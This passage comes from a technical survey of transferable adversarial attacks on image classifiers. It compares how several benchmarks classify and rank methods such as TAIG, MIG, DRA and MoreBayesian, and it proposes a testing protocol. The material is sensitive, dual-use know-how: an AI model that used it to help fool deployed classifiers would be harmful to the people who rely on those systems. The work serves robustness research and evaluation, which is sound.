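where $L$ is the quantity whose change the method explains, such as the loss. The integral averages the gradient over copies of the image that run from black ($a = 0$) to full brightness ($a = 1$). Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and its gradients at four points along the way are 4, 2, −1 and −1. Their average is 1, so the integrated gradient is about 0.5, and the attack raises the pixel. An attack that used only the last gradient would lower it.

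The basic version of TAIG moves each pixel according to the sign of its integrated gradient. MIG adds the integrated gradients from successive steps together with momentum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{IG(x_t)}{\|IG(x_t)\|_1}$$

If $\mu$ is zero, MIG uses only the current integrated gradient. Dividing it by its norm does not change any signs, so MIG takes the same step as basic TAIG if both use the same reference image and sample points. TAIG also has a version that follows a random path between the reference image and the input image.

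Wang and colleagues nevertheless put MIG in the gradient-based class and TAIG under advanced objectives. Gu and colleagues also put them in different classes, TAIG under data augmentation and MIG under optimisation technique. TAA-Bench classifies both MIG and FIA as target modification.

Gu and colleagues' label for TAIG has a mathematical basis. Pixel values are never negative, so multiplying by $x_i$ can't reverse the sign of the average gradient. Basic TAIG therefore takes its direction from gradients averaged over darker copies of the image, much as SI does. The two methods differ in the brightness levels they use and the weight they give each copy.

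The 2026 benchmark supports this comparison. The averages in the table leave out the substitute, ResNet-50.

| Attack | Class in the benchmark | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | gradient-based | 36.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| TAIG | objective | 48.3% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| MI-FGSM | gradient-based | 57.9% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| SI | input transformation | 70.2% | 24.5% | 17.7% | 43.5% |
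| MIG | gradient-based | 69.0% | 24.8% | 18.6% | 43.6% |

The scores of MIG and SI, which both use momentum here, differ by at most 1.2 percentage points on each of the twelve models and defences. One would expect such close scores if both attacks mainly average over darker copies of the image, though they don't prove that the attacks produce the same images. The similarity is easy to miss because the benchmark reports the two classes in separate tables.

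TAIG scores much lower than MIG, possibly because it ran without momentum. Wang and colleagues use MI as the default back-end except for attacks that change the optimisation procedure, and they may have treated TAIG as one of those. The gap is smaller when each attack is compared with its own baseline, since TAIG leads I-FGSM by 7 points and MIG leads MI by 10. Running TAIG with momentum would show whether any important difference remains.

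The same benchmark puts other similar methods in different classes. ILPD and DHF both mix the features of the altered image with those of clean images, but ILPD is listed under advanced objectives and DHF under model-related methods. ILPD averages 59.6% and DHF 45.2%, so comparing them directly might show which details of the mixing matter. FoolMix, in the gradient-based class, blends the image with random blocks of pixels, while Admix, an input transformation, blends it with another image. FoolMix also combines gradients for several random labels, which is a better reason for separating it from Admix.

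### Can a classifier recognise the categories?

The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained to recognise attacks from the altered images also offers a test of the categories. They altered 500 photographs with each of 24 attacks (their 23 transfer attacks and the PGD baseline). For each attack, they trained the classifier, a ResNet-18, on 400 of the altered images and tested it on the other 100.

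Its accuracy was 60.43% for individual attacks and 75.61% for categories. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their classification is reliable because it captures the signature of each category.

Accuracy is higher for categories partly because the task is easier. Naming the right attack also gives the right category, so grouping the attacks cannot lower accuracy. A random guess among the 24 attacks would name the right attack about 4% of the time and the right category about 19% of the time.

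If Zhao and colleagues calculated category accuracy from the same predictions, about 38% of the wrong predictions were other attacks from the correct category. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other 23 attacks, that figure would be only about 16%. Attacks in the same category therefore seem to leave more similar patterns than attacks in different categories.

The classifier always recognised generators, which raised its overall accuracy. Without them, it named the correct attack about 50% of the time and the correct category about 69% of the time. It had particular difficulty with input augmentations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of fine and coarse patterns in that category. These results weaken the claim that every category has a clear signature.

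The classifier may also have recognised the attacks' settings instead of their techniques. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient stabilisation attacks for 10 steps and the other iterative attacks for 50, and most of their feature attacks used the same layer. Training the classifier to distinguish PGD images made with 10 steps from those made with 50 would show how much the number of steps contributes.

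In a second test, Zhao and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the victim's wrong answers instead of the images, using the classes that the victim ranked highest. Its best accuracy was 18.5%, with the top five classes. Gradient stabilisation and input augmentation both spread the wrong answers fairly evenly over many classes, while the other categories concentrated them on fewer. This similarity gives some support to TA-Bench's decision to group momentum with augmentation.

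In the study with ten graduate students, Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks in the same category were generally more similar than attacks in different categories. But the students judged which of two images had higher visual quality, so "similar" meant similar in quality, and the perturbations could still look quite different.

None of these tests compares the five categories with another classification. Zhao and colleagues' predictions could provide such a comparison if the attacks were regrouped according to TA-Bench or the 2026 benchmark. The share of mistakes that stay within a category would then need to be recalculated, with chance levels adjusted for group size. For VT, this would test whether the classifier confuses its images more often with those of DI or those of MI. The result would only concern visible patterns, and two techniques can produce similar perturbations for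 different reasons, as TI and patch-wise PI do when they spread changes over neighbouring pixels.

### Which scheme suits which purpose

Of the six schemes, the 2026 benchmark has the broadest coverage for finding a method in the literature. Its tables of untargeted attacks contain 105 entries, and it is the only scheme with separate classes for ensembles, generators and changes to the model. BlackboxBench has no generator category among its transfer attacks. The scheme by Zhao and colleagues has no category for ordinary ensembles, so Suya and colleagues put these under surrogate refinement when they adopted its terms. TAA-Bench has no obvious place for a method such as DRA.

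Broad coverage makes the classes less uniform. In the 2026 benchmark, the gradient-based and model-related classes have 27 entries each, which together make up more than half the total. The model-related class includes quick changes to the backward pass, methods that fine-tune the substitute, and methods that run only on vision transformers. TA-Bench has a separate category for fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues expect future attacks to fit their categories unless an attack has a completely new design, because the categories correspond to the main components of an attack. This is plausible, since almost any change to an iterative attack affects the image, model, loss or gradient. But a new method can change several of these. AWT, for example, adjusts the model and averages gradients over nearby images, so it could go in more than one category.

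Category names can also change while the methods stay the same. In the first version of their survey, Gu and colleagues called their two main groups "surrogate model-based" and "generative model-based". The later names are clearer because generative attacks also use a surrogate model to train the generator.

The code in BlackboxBench is a better guide to combining attacks than its four categories are. Momentum (MI), NI and SGM all belong to the optimisation category. An attacker can easily use MI with SGM because they change different steps of the attack, but MI and NI are alternatives. The code by Zheng and colleagues shows this difference because it separates the calculation of the gradient from the choice of update direction.

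Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking within a category stayed largely the same after they added an attack from another category, but TA-Bench contains a clear exception. RFA is stronger than MoreBayesian with plain I-FGSM but much weaker with the back-end of four augmentations. Researchers therefore still need to test combinations of methods, rather than assume that the best method in each category will also be best in combination.

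Giving each method several labels would avoid many of the problems above, because the labels would cover every part the method changes instead of only the most important one. The table does this for seven methods, with a dash where a method keeps the ordinary procedure.

| Method | Substitute | Where it measures gradients | Loss | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | – | darker copies | – | – |
| TAIG | – | darker copies | – | – |
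| MIG | – | darker copies | – | momentum |
| VT | – | noisy copies | – | correction from the previous step |
| FIA | – | masked copies, before the first step | weighted features | – |
| LGV | fine-tuned snapshots | – | – | – |
| AWT | weights adjusted at each step | nearby images | – | – |

The table shows that SI is an obvious baseline for TAIG, and SI with momentum for MIG. It also shows that LGV could supply the networks for either attack. Describing each change still takes judgment, since VT's noise could count as an augmentation or as a search near the current image. But the label would no longer determine a single group of attacks to compare VT with.

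## How the choice of category changes benchmark results

When a benchmark ranks attacks within categories, moving an attack to a different category can change its rank. Even so, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues both recommend ranking attacks this way. They found that papers on new attacks often didn't compare them with the most similar existing attacks. For example, the paper that introduced TI never compared it directly with DI, although both transform the input image.

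### The argument for ranking only rivals

The case for comparing within categories has three steps:

1. Methods that change the same part of an attack are rivals, because an attacker has to choose one of them.
2. Methods that change different parts can work together, so an attacker can use both.
3. A ranking is a tool for choosing, so it should contain only rivals.

In the 2026 benchmark, DI has a slightly higher average than SGM, but the two change different parts of the attack and may do better together than alone. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that comparisons across categories "may be misleading" and suggest testing how well attacks from different categories combine. Comparing similar attacks also makes results easier to explain, because if two attacks differ only in how they transform the image, the transformation must cause any difference in their scores.

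The first two steps both have exceptions. Input augmentations share a category, but an attacker can combine them, and TA-Bench's strongest back-end uses four at once. Some methods that change different parts can't be combined. For example, a generator attack has no loop in which to use momentum. Zheng and colleagues also marked some of their pairs as incompatible.

A more practical objection is that an attacker wants the strongest attack, whatever its category, and so does a company testing how badly its classifier could fail. Zheng and colleagues take this view and rank whole categories. They name fine-tuned substitutes as the most promising but note that these take more computation.

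One view is that an overall ranking should compare complete attacks, each with its own substitute, augmentations, loss and optimiser, instead of single methods. The two kinds of ranking can differ greatly. Li and colleagues tested LinBP on 15 additional victim models, using four augmentations and momentum. With ConvNeXt-B as the substitute, LinBP lowered average victim accuracy from 42.48% to 30.81%, the best result in that test. But averaged over all ten substitutes, LinBP raised victim accuracy from 52.65% to 64.06%. An attacker therefore has reason to consider LinBP with ConvNeXt-B, but these results don't show that it generally improves attacks.

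### Rankings that change with the back-end

The argument also depends on the best method in a category staying the best when an attacker combines it with methods from other categories. Li and colleagues tested this in TA-Bench by running the gradient-computation and substitute-training methods both on plain I-FGSM and on the best combination from their first category, which covers input augmentation and the optimiser.

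The table shows average victim accuracy for substitute training on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255. Lower values mean a stronger attack. "Strong" stands for the combined back-end. The robust victims are three adversarially trained models.

| Substitute | Nine main victims, plain | Nine main victims, strong | Fifteen others, plain | Fifteen others, strong | Three robust, plain | Three robust, strong |
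|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.79% | 35.70% | 89.95% | 52.38% | 95.57% | 94.17% |
| RFA | 47.49% | 43.00% | 63.93% | 62.08% | 91.83% | 86.37% |
| DRA | 48.55% | 51.10% | 65.76% | 68.80% | 91.35% | 88.32% |
| LGV | 74.84% | 31.82% | 78.37% | 50.79% | 95.31% | 93.25% |
| MoreBayesian | 63.40% | 27.09% | 68.18% | 47.13% | 95.21% | 92.97% |

On the nine main victim models, RFA leads with plain I-FGSM, and MoreBayesian is 16 points behind. With the strong back-end, MoreBayesian leads by almost 5 points, while RFA and DRA do worse than using no training method. A researcher who tested only one back-end would therefore recommend RFA or advise against it depending on which one they used. The same reversal occurs on the fifteen other victims, but on the robust victims RFA and DRA stay ahead with both back-ends. Li and colleagues attribute RFA's lead there to the adversarial training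 it shares with those victims.

The results also depend on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, RFA and DRA no longer weaken the strong back-end. RFA lowers victim accuracy from 15.30% to 9.67%, and DRA lowers it slightly, to 14.66%. Zheng and colleagues also found that DRA needs a larger budget than most attacks to work well.

This helps to explain why DRA ranks first among the training methods in the 2026 benchmark, which uses a budget of 16/255 and a simple back-end. DRA also came first in TA-Bench when Li and colleagues used that budget with plain I-FGSM. Victim accuracy was 13.43% with DRA, compared with 15.18% for RFA, 30.89% for MoreBayesian and 52.81% for LGV.

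The rankings of the gradient-computation methods change even more. The next table shows five of these methods on DeiT-B, a vision transformer, against the fifteen additional victim models at 8/255.

| Method | Plain I-FGSM | Strong back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% | 48.85% |
| NAA | 78.87% | 46.53% |
| FIA | 84.98% | 53.32% |
| SGM | 92.02% | 40.91% |
| PNA | 92.03% | 37.73% |
| SE | 93.35% | 36.42% |

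With plain I-FGSM, the feature attacks NAA and FIA are clearly the best, and SE hardly helps. With the strong back-end, SE is the best, and FIA is worse than using no method. On the nine main victims at 16/255, the same change of back-end again moves SE from last of the five to first, so the reversal doesn't depend on the small budget.

The benefits of feature attacks and input augmentations probably overlap, so using both adds little. The layers that Li and colleagues chose for each back-end support this. NAA worked best on the fourth of DeiT-B's twelve blocks with plain I-FGSM, but on the twelfth with the strong back-end. FIA's best layer also moved to the last block on all three plain vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B). With the augmentations in place, attacking a middle layer no longer seemed to help. SE, PNA and SGM change how the network produces predictions or gradients,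 which augmentations don't do, so their benefits may combine better with those of augmentations.

Zhao and colleagues found more stable rankings, but they added only DI or MI to each attack and crafted their images on convolutional networks. Li and colleagues added four augmentations together with momentum. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' test with this stronger back-end, and then with a transformer as the substitute, would show which difference matters. Until then, a ranking within a category is reliable only for back-ends similar to the one tested.

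### Settings that come with the category

An attack's category can also determine how many steps and input copies it gets. Zhao and colleagues run gradient stabilisation attacks for 10 steps and other iterative attacks for 50, and they give input augmentations five copies of the image per step. They class VT as an input augmentation, so it runs for 50 steps with five copies. If they had classed it as a gradient stabilisation attack, it would have run for 10 steps, and the rule for copies would not have applied.

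Wang and colleagues run all untargeted iterative attacks for ten steps, but they use their default back-end, MI-FGSM, only for attacks that don't change the optimisation procedure. A method classified as a new objective can therefore get momentum from the back-end, while one classified as a new optimiser has momentum only if its own design includes it.

These choices are reasonable within a category, but they make scores from different categories hard to compare. In the main results of Zhao and colleagues, MI uses 10 gradients per image, FIA about 80 and DI 250. The same table lists DI at 99.0% on DenseNet-121 and MI at 85.7%, but DI uses 25 times as many gradients as MI.

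### Moving MoreBayesian to another class

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MoreBayesian has the highest average of the eight ensemble attacks. TA-Bench and BlackboxBench instead group it with DRA, because both methods fine-tune a substitute model. That grouping would move MoreBayesian to Wang and colleagues' model-related class, where its average would rank fourth of 28, behind DRA, LL2S and AWT.

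The published averages aren't a fair basis for this comparison because they include results on the substitute models: four convolutional networks for the ensemble attacks, ResNet-50 for DRA and AWT, and a ViT for LL2S. The third column of the next table covers only the eight models and defences that none of these attacks used as a substitute. The last column also leaves out DiffPure.

| Attack | Published average | Average of 8 | Average of 7, without DiffPure |
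|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 86.4% | 83.0% | 84.1% |
| LL2S | 75.6% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| AWT | 74.4% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| MoreBayesian | 74.1% | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| AdaEA (second in the ensemble class) | 67.1% | 55.2% | 60.1% |

MoreBayesian remains fourth on the eight shared victims, and DRA's lead over it grows from 12 points to 19. MoreBayesian's position behind LL2S and AWT is much less certain. AWT fools the DiffPure defence 49.2% of the time and MoreBayesian only 24.8%, but without DiffPure, LL2S, AWT and MoreBayesian are almost level. AWT and MoreBayesian each beat the other on four of the eight victims.

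The comparison has other limits. Most of AWT's strength comes from gradient averaging, and MoreBayesian may have started from four networks instead of one. The ranking could also change with the back-end, as it does for DRA and MoreBayesian in TA-Bench.

BlackboxBench puts DRA and MoreBayesian in the same category, but Zheng and colleagues found that which one was better depended on the type of attack and the limit on the perturbation. DRA was better for untargeted attacks that limited the change to each colour value. MoreBayesian was better for untargeted attacks that limited the perturbation's overall length, and for targeted attacks with either limit.

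MoreBayesian's first place in the 2026 benchmark mainly means that it beats the other attacks in the ensemble class. Its lead over them is solid, at 7 to 10 points in every column of the table. But a developer who can fine-tune a network should also look at DRA, which is in a different table.

### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Ranking similar attacks together shows how often a newer attack fails to improve on an older one. The 2026 benchmark lists attacks in order of publication. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VT have lower averages than VT, and six of the 15 input transformations listed after DEM score clearly below it. The table shows examples, with averages that exclude the substitute model.

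| Newer attack | What it does | Average | Older rival | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-FGTM | replaces the sign function and adapts the step size | 31.0% | MI | 33.1% |
| LPM | searches for a mask that hides parts of the image | 34.8% | DI | 45.6% |
| ATTA | trains a network to find harmful transformations | 35.3% | DI | 45.6% |
| MaskBlock | masks one block of the image at a time | 36.9% | DI | 45.6% |
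| ANA | uses an extra network to direct attention to important regions | 33.0% | MI | 33.1% |

Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in earlier papers and give AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, another attack with adaptive steps, as examples of newer attacks that don't beat VT. But VT computes about 21 gradients per step at its usual settings, while these two attacks, as Wang and colleagues describe them, seem to need only one. MI is a fairer comparison because it also computes one gradient per step. AI-FGTM does worse than MI too, but AdaMSI-FGM averages 34.9%, almost 2 points higher than MI.

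The evidence against LPM, ATTA and MaskBlock is stronger. DI in its usual form computes one gradient per step and needs no preparation. ATTA trains a network, LPM searches for a mask, and MaskBlock computes gradients for several masked copies. All three require more computation than DI but score about 9 to 11 points lower.

Even so, a low score in one benchmark doesn't prove that an attack is useless. FIA's small gain over MI in this benchmark, for example, is probably due to its settings. Before dismissing one of these attacks, a researcher should reproduce a result from its original paper and then change one setting at a time.

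### Differences between the benchmarks

Three benchmarks supply most of the scores for comparing categories, and their settings differ in almost every respect.

| Setting | TA-Bench | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 that all ten victims classify correctly | 5,000 that four convolutional networks classify correctly | 1,000 |
| Main budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
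| Steps, untargeted | 100 | 10 or 50 | 10 |
| Substitutes | up to ten | mainly ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, a ViT or four networks |
| Undefended victims | nine per substitute, then fifteen more | four | up to seven |
| Preparation of images | each victim's own resizing and cropping | none after the attack | all resized to 224 by 224 pixels |

The choice of victim models can change which substitute model appears better. Li and colleagues ran SGM with the strong back-end, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B as substitutes and measuring the victims' accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger. ResNet-50 was the better substitute against VGG-19 (2.72%, compared with 28.32% for ViT-B) and Inception v3 (7.92%, compared with 36.40%). But averaged over all nine victims, ViT-B was better, at 28.80% compared with 31.97% for ResNet-50.

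Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success. Their adversarially trained defence, AT, misclassifies 39.7% of images made with I-FGSM, 40.6% with MI and 41.4% with DI. These similar rates suggest that AT gets nearly 40% of the images wrong without any attack. If so, those errors alone add about 3 points to every published average. Reporting each victim's error rate on clean images would reveal this. Zhao and colleagues report that rate, and their ViT misclassifies 5.3% of clean images, about a quarter of plain PGD's 21.2% success rate.

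**Preprocessing.** A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it. Many earlier papers skipped this step and fed altered images straight into the victim model, but Li and colleagues use each victim's own procedure. For ResNet-50, they resize the altered image to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 by 224. Using these procedures raised average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%, which means that about one in eight previously successful attacks failed.

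Attack code often keeps colour values as fractions, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues advise saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. With their step size of 1.6 levels, a value of 120 could become 124.8 after three steps, which rounds to 125. PNG stores the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression discards fine detail and may remove part of the perturbation, so a test should state which format it used.

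Two papers can both use "ResNet-50" but attack networks with different weights. The torchvision library has released newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues describe these weights as more robust and recommend the library's "DEFAULT" option, which selects them. Naming the exact version would be safer, because the default can change again.

The choice of downloaded network matters even more for RFA, where the network is the method itself. Zhao and colleagues tested RFA with two robust ResNet-50s. One was slightly robust, trained against perturbations with an overall length of 0.1, and the other was more robust, trained against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. On DenseNet-121, RFA reached 99.1% with the slightly robust network but only 77.7% with the more robust one, below plain PGD at 79.6%. On ViT, the slightly robust network reached 63.1%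 and the more robust one 73.3%. RFA can therefore look like one of the best or one of the worst methods in its category, depending on which network the tester downloads.

The choice of images seems to matter much less. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images, the attacks with random components had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images and found that the rankings stayed the same. Sampling error can't explain a 20-point difference between benchmarks, but it could explain the 0.3-point difference between AWT and MoreBayesian in the published averages.

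### Computing cost

Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation extra gradients require, but their own tables give only success rates. Readers can roughly count the gradients for four of their gradient-based attacks by assuming ten steps and each attack's usual number of samples.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | 33.1% |
| EMI | 110 | 50.9% |
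| MEF | 200 | 75.7% |
| VT | 210 | 48.8% |

MEF and VT compute almost the same number of gradients, so the 27-point gap between them probably reflects a difference in how well they use their samples. EMI does slightly better than VT with about half the gradients. Comparing any of the three with MI shows only that the method and the extra gradients help together. Separating their effects requires a baseline with the same number of gradients, as in the matched tests of VT, TAIG and IR.

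TA-Bench controls computation more closely. Li and colleagues limited augmentations to one altered copy per step. They also drew only one network per step for LGV and MoreBayesian, so MoreBayesian's lead with the strong back-end doesn't come from averaging over many networks. These limits make some methods weaker than their inventors intended.

Counting gradient computations leaves out the time spent preparing the network. DRA's 160 hours of fine-tuning add almost ten minutes per image when spread over the 1,000 images of the 2026 benchmark, but only about 0.6 seconds per image over a million images. A single total wouldn't show this difference, so researchers should report preparation time and computation per image separately. They should also state whether an attacker could download the prepared network instead of preparing one.

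### A protocol for testing a new attack

Taken together, the recommendations in these papers suggest the following procedure, extended here to cover methods that fit more than one category.

1. **List every part the attack changes, and choose rivals for each.** Zhao and colleagues recommend comparisons within one category. An attack such as AWT needs rivals among both the fine-tuning and the gradient-averaging methods. Old methods belong on the list too, because DI still beats many newer ones.
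2. **Give the rivals equal resources.** They should have the same budget and the same number of gradients per image. If the attack averages gradients over altered copies, Li and colleagues recommend including a plain baseline that does the same.
3. **Tune the settings on separate images and models.** Li and colleagues used 500 separate images for tuning, but their nine main victims also served as tuning models. They added the fifteen other victims to check that the results held elsewhere.
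4. **Plot success against the number of steps.** Zhao and colleagues recommend this because some attacks peak within ten steps and others need about fifty. A single fixed number favours one group.
5. **Test the attack on a simple and a strong back-end.** Several substitutes and victims are necessary as well, including convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. At least two budgets, such as 8/255 and 16/255, would show whether the ranking depends on the size of the perturbation.
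6. **Test the images as a victim would receive them.** This means saving them to a stated file format and then applying each victim's own resizing and cropping. The report on the test should also identify the exact weights of every model.
7. **Publish the score for each victim.** Averages should leave out the substitutes, and readers also need each victim's error rate on clean images.
8. **Report cost and visibility.** Cost includes preparation, gradients per image and running time. Zhao and colleagues recommend several measures of visibility, because attacks with the same budget can look quite different. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which lower is better, DI scores 0.176 and MI 0.290, although both may change each colour value by up to 16 levels.

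A useful first test of DRA and MoreBayesian would start both from the same ResNet-50 and run each with I-FGSM and with the strong back-end, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Each step would use one network, so that both methods use the same number of gradients. These eight runs would show how far the ranking of the two methods depends on the budget and the back-end.
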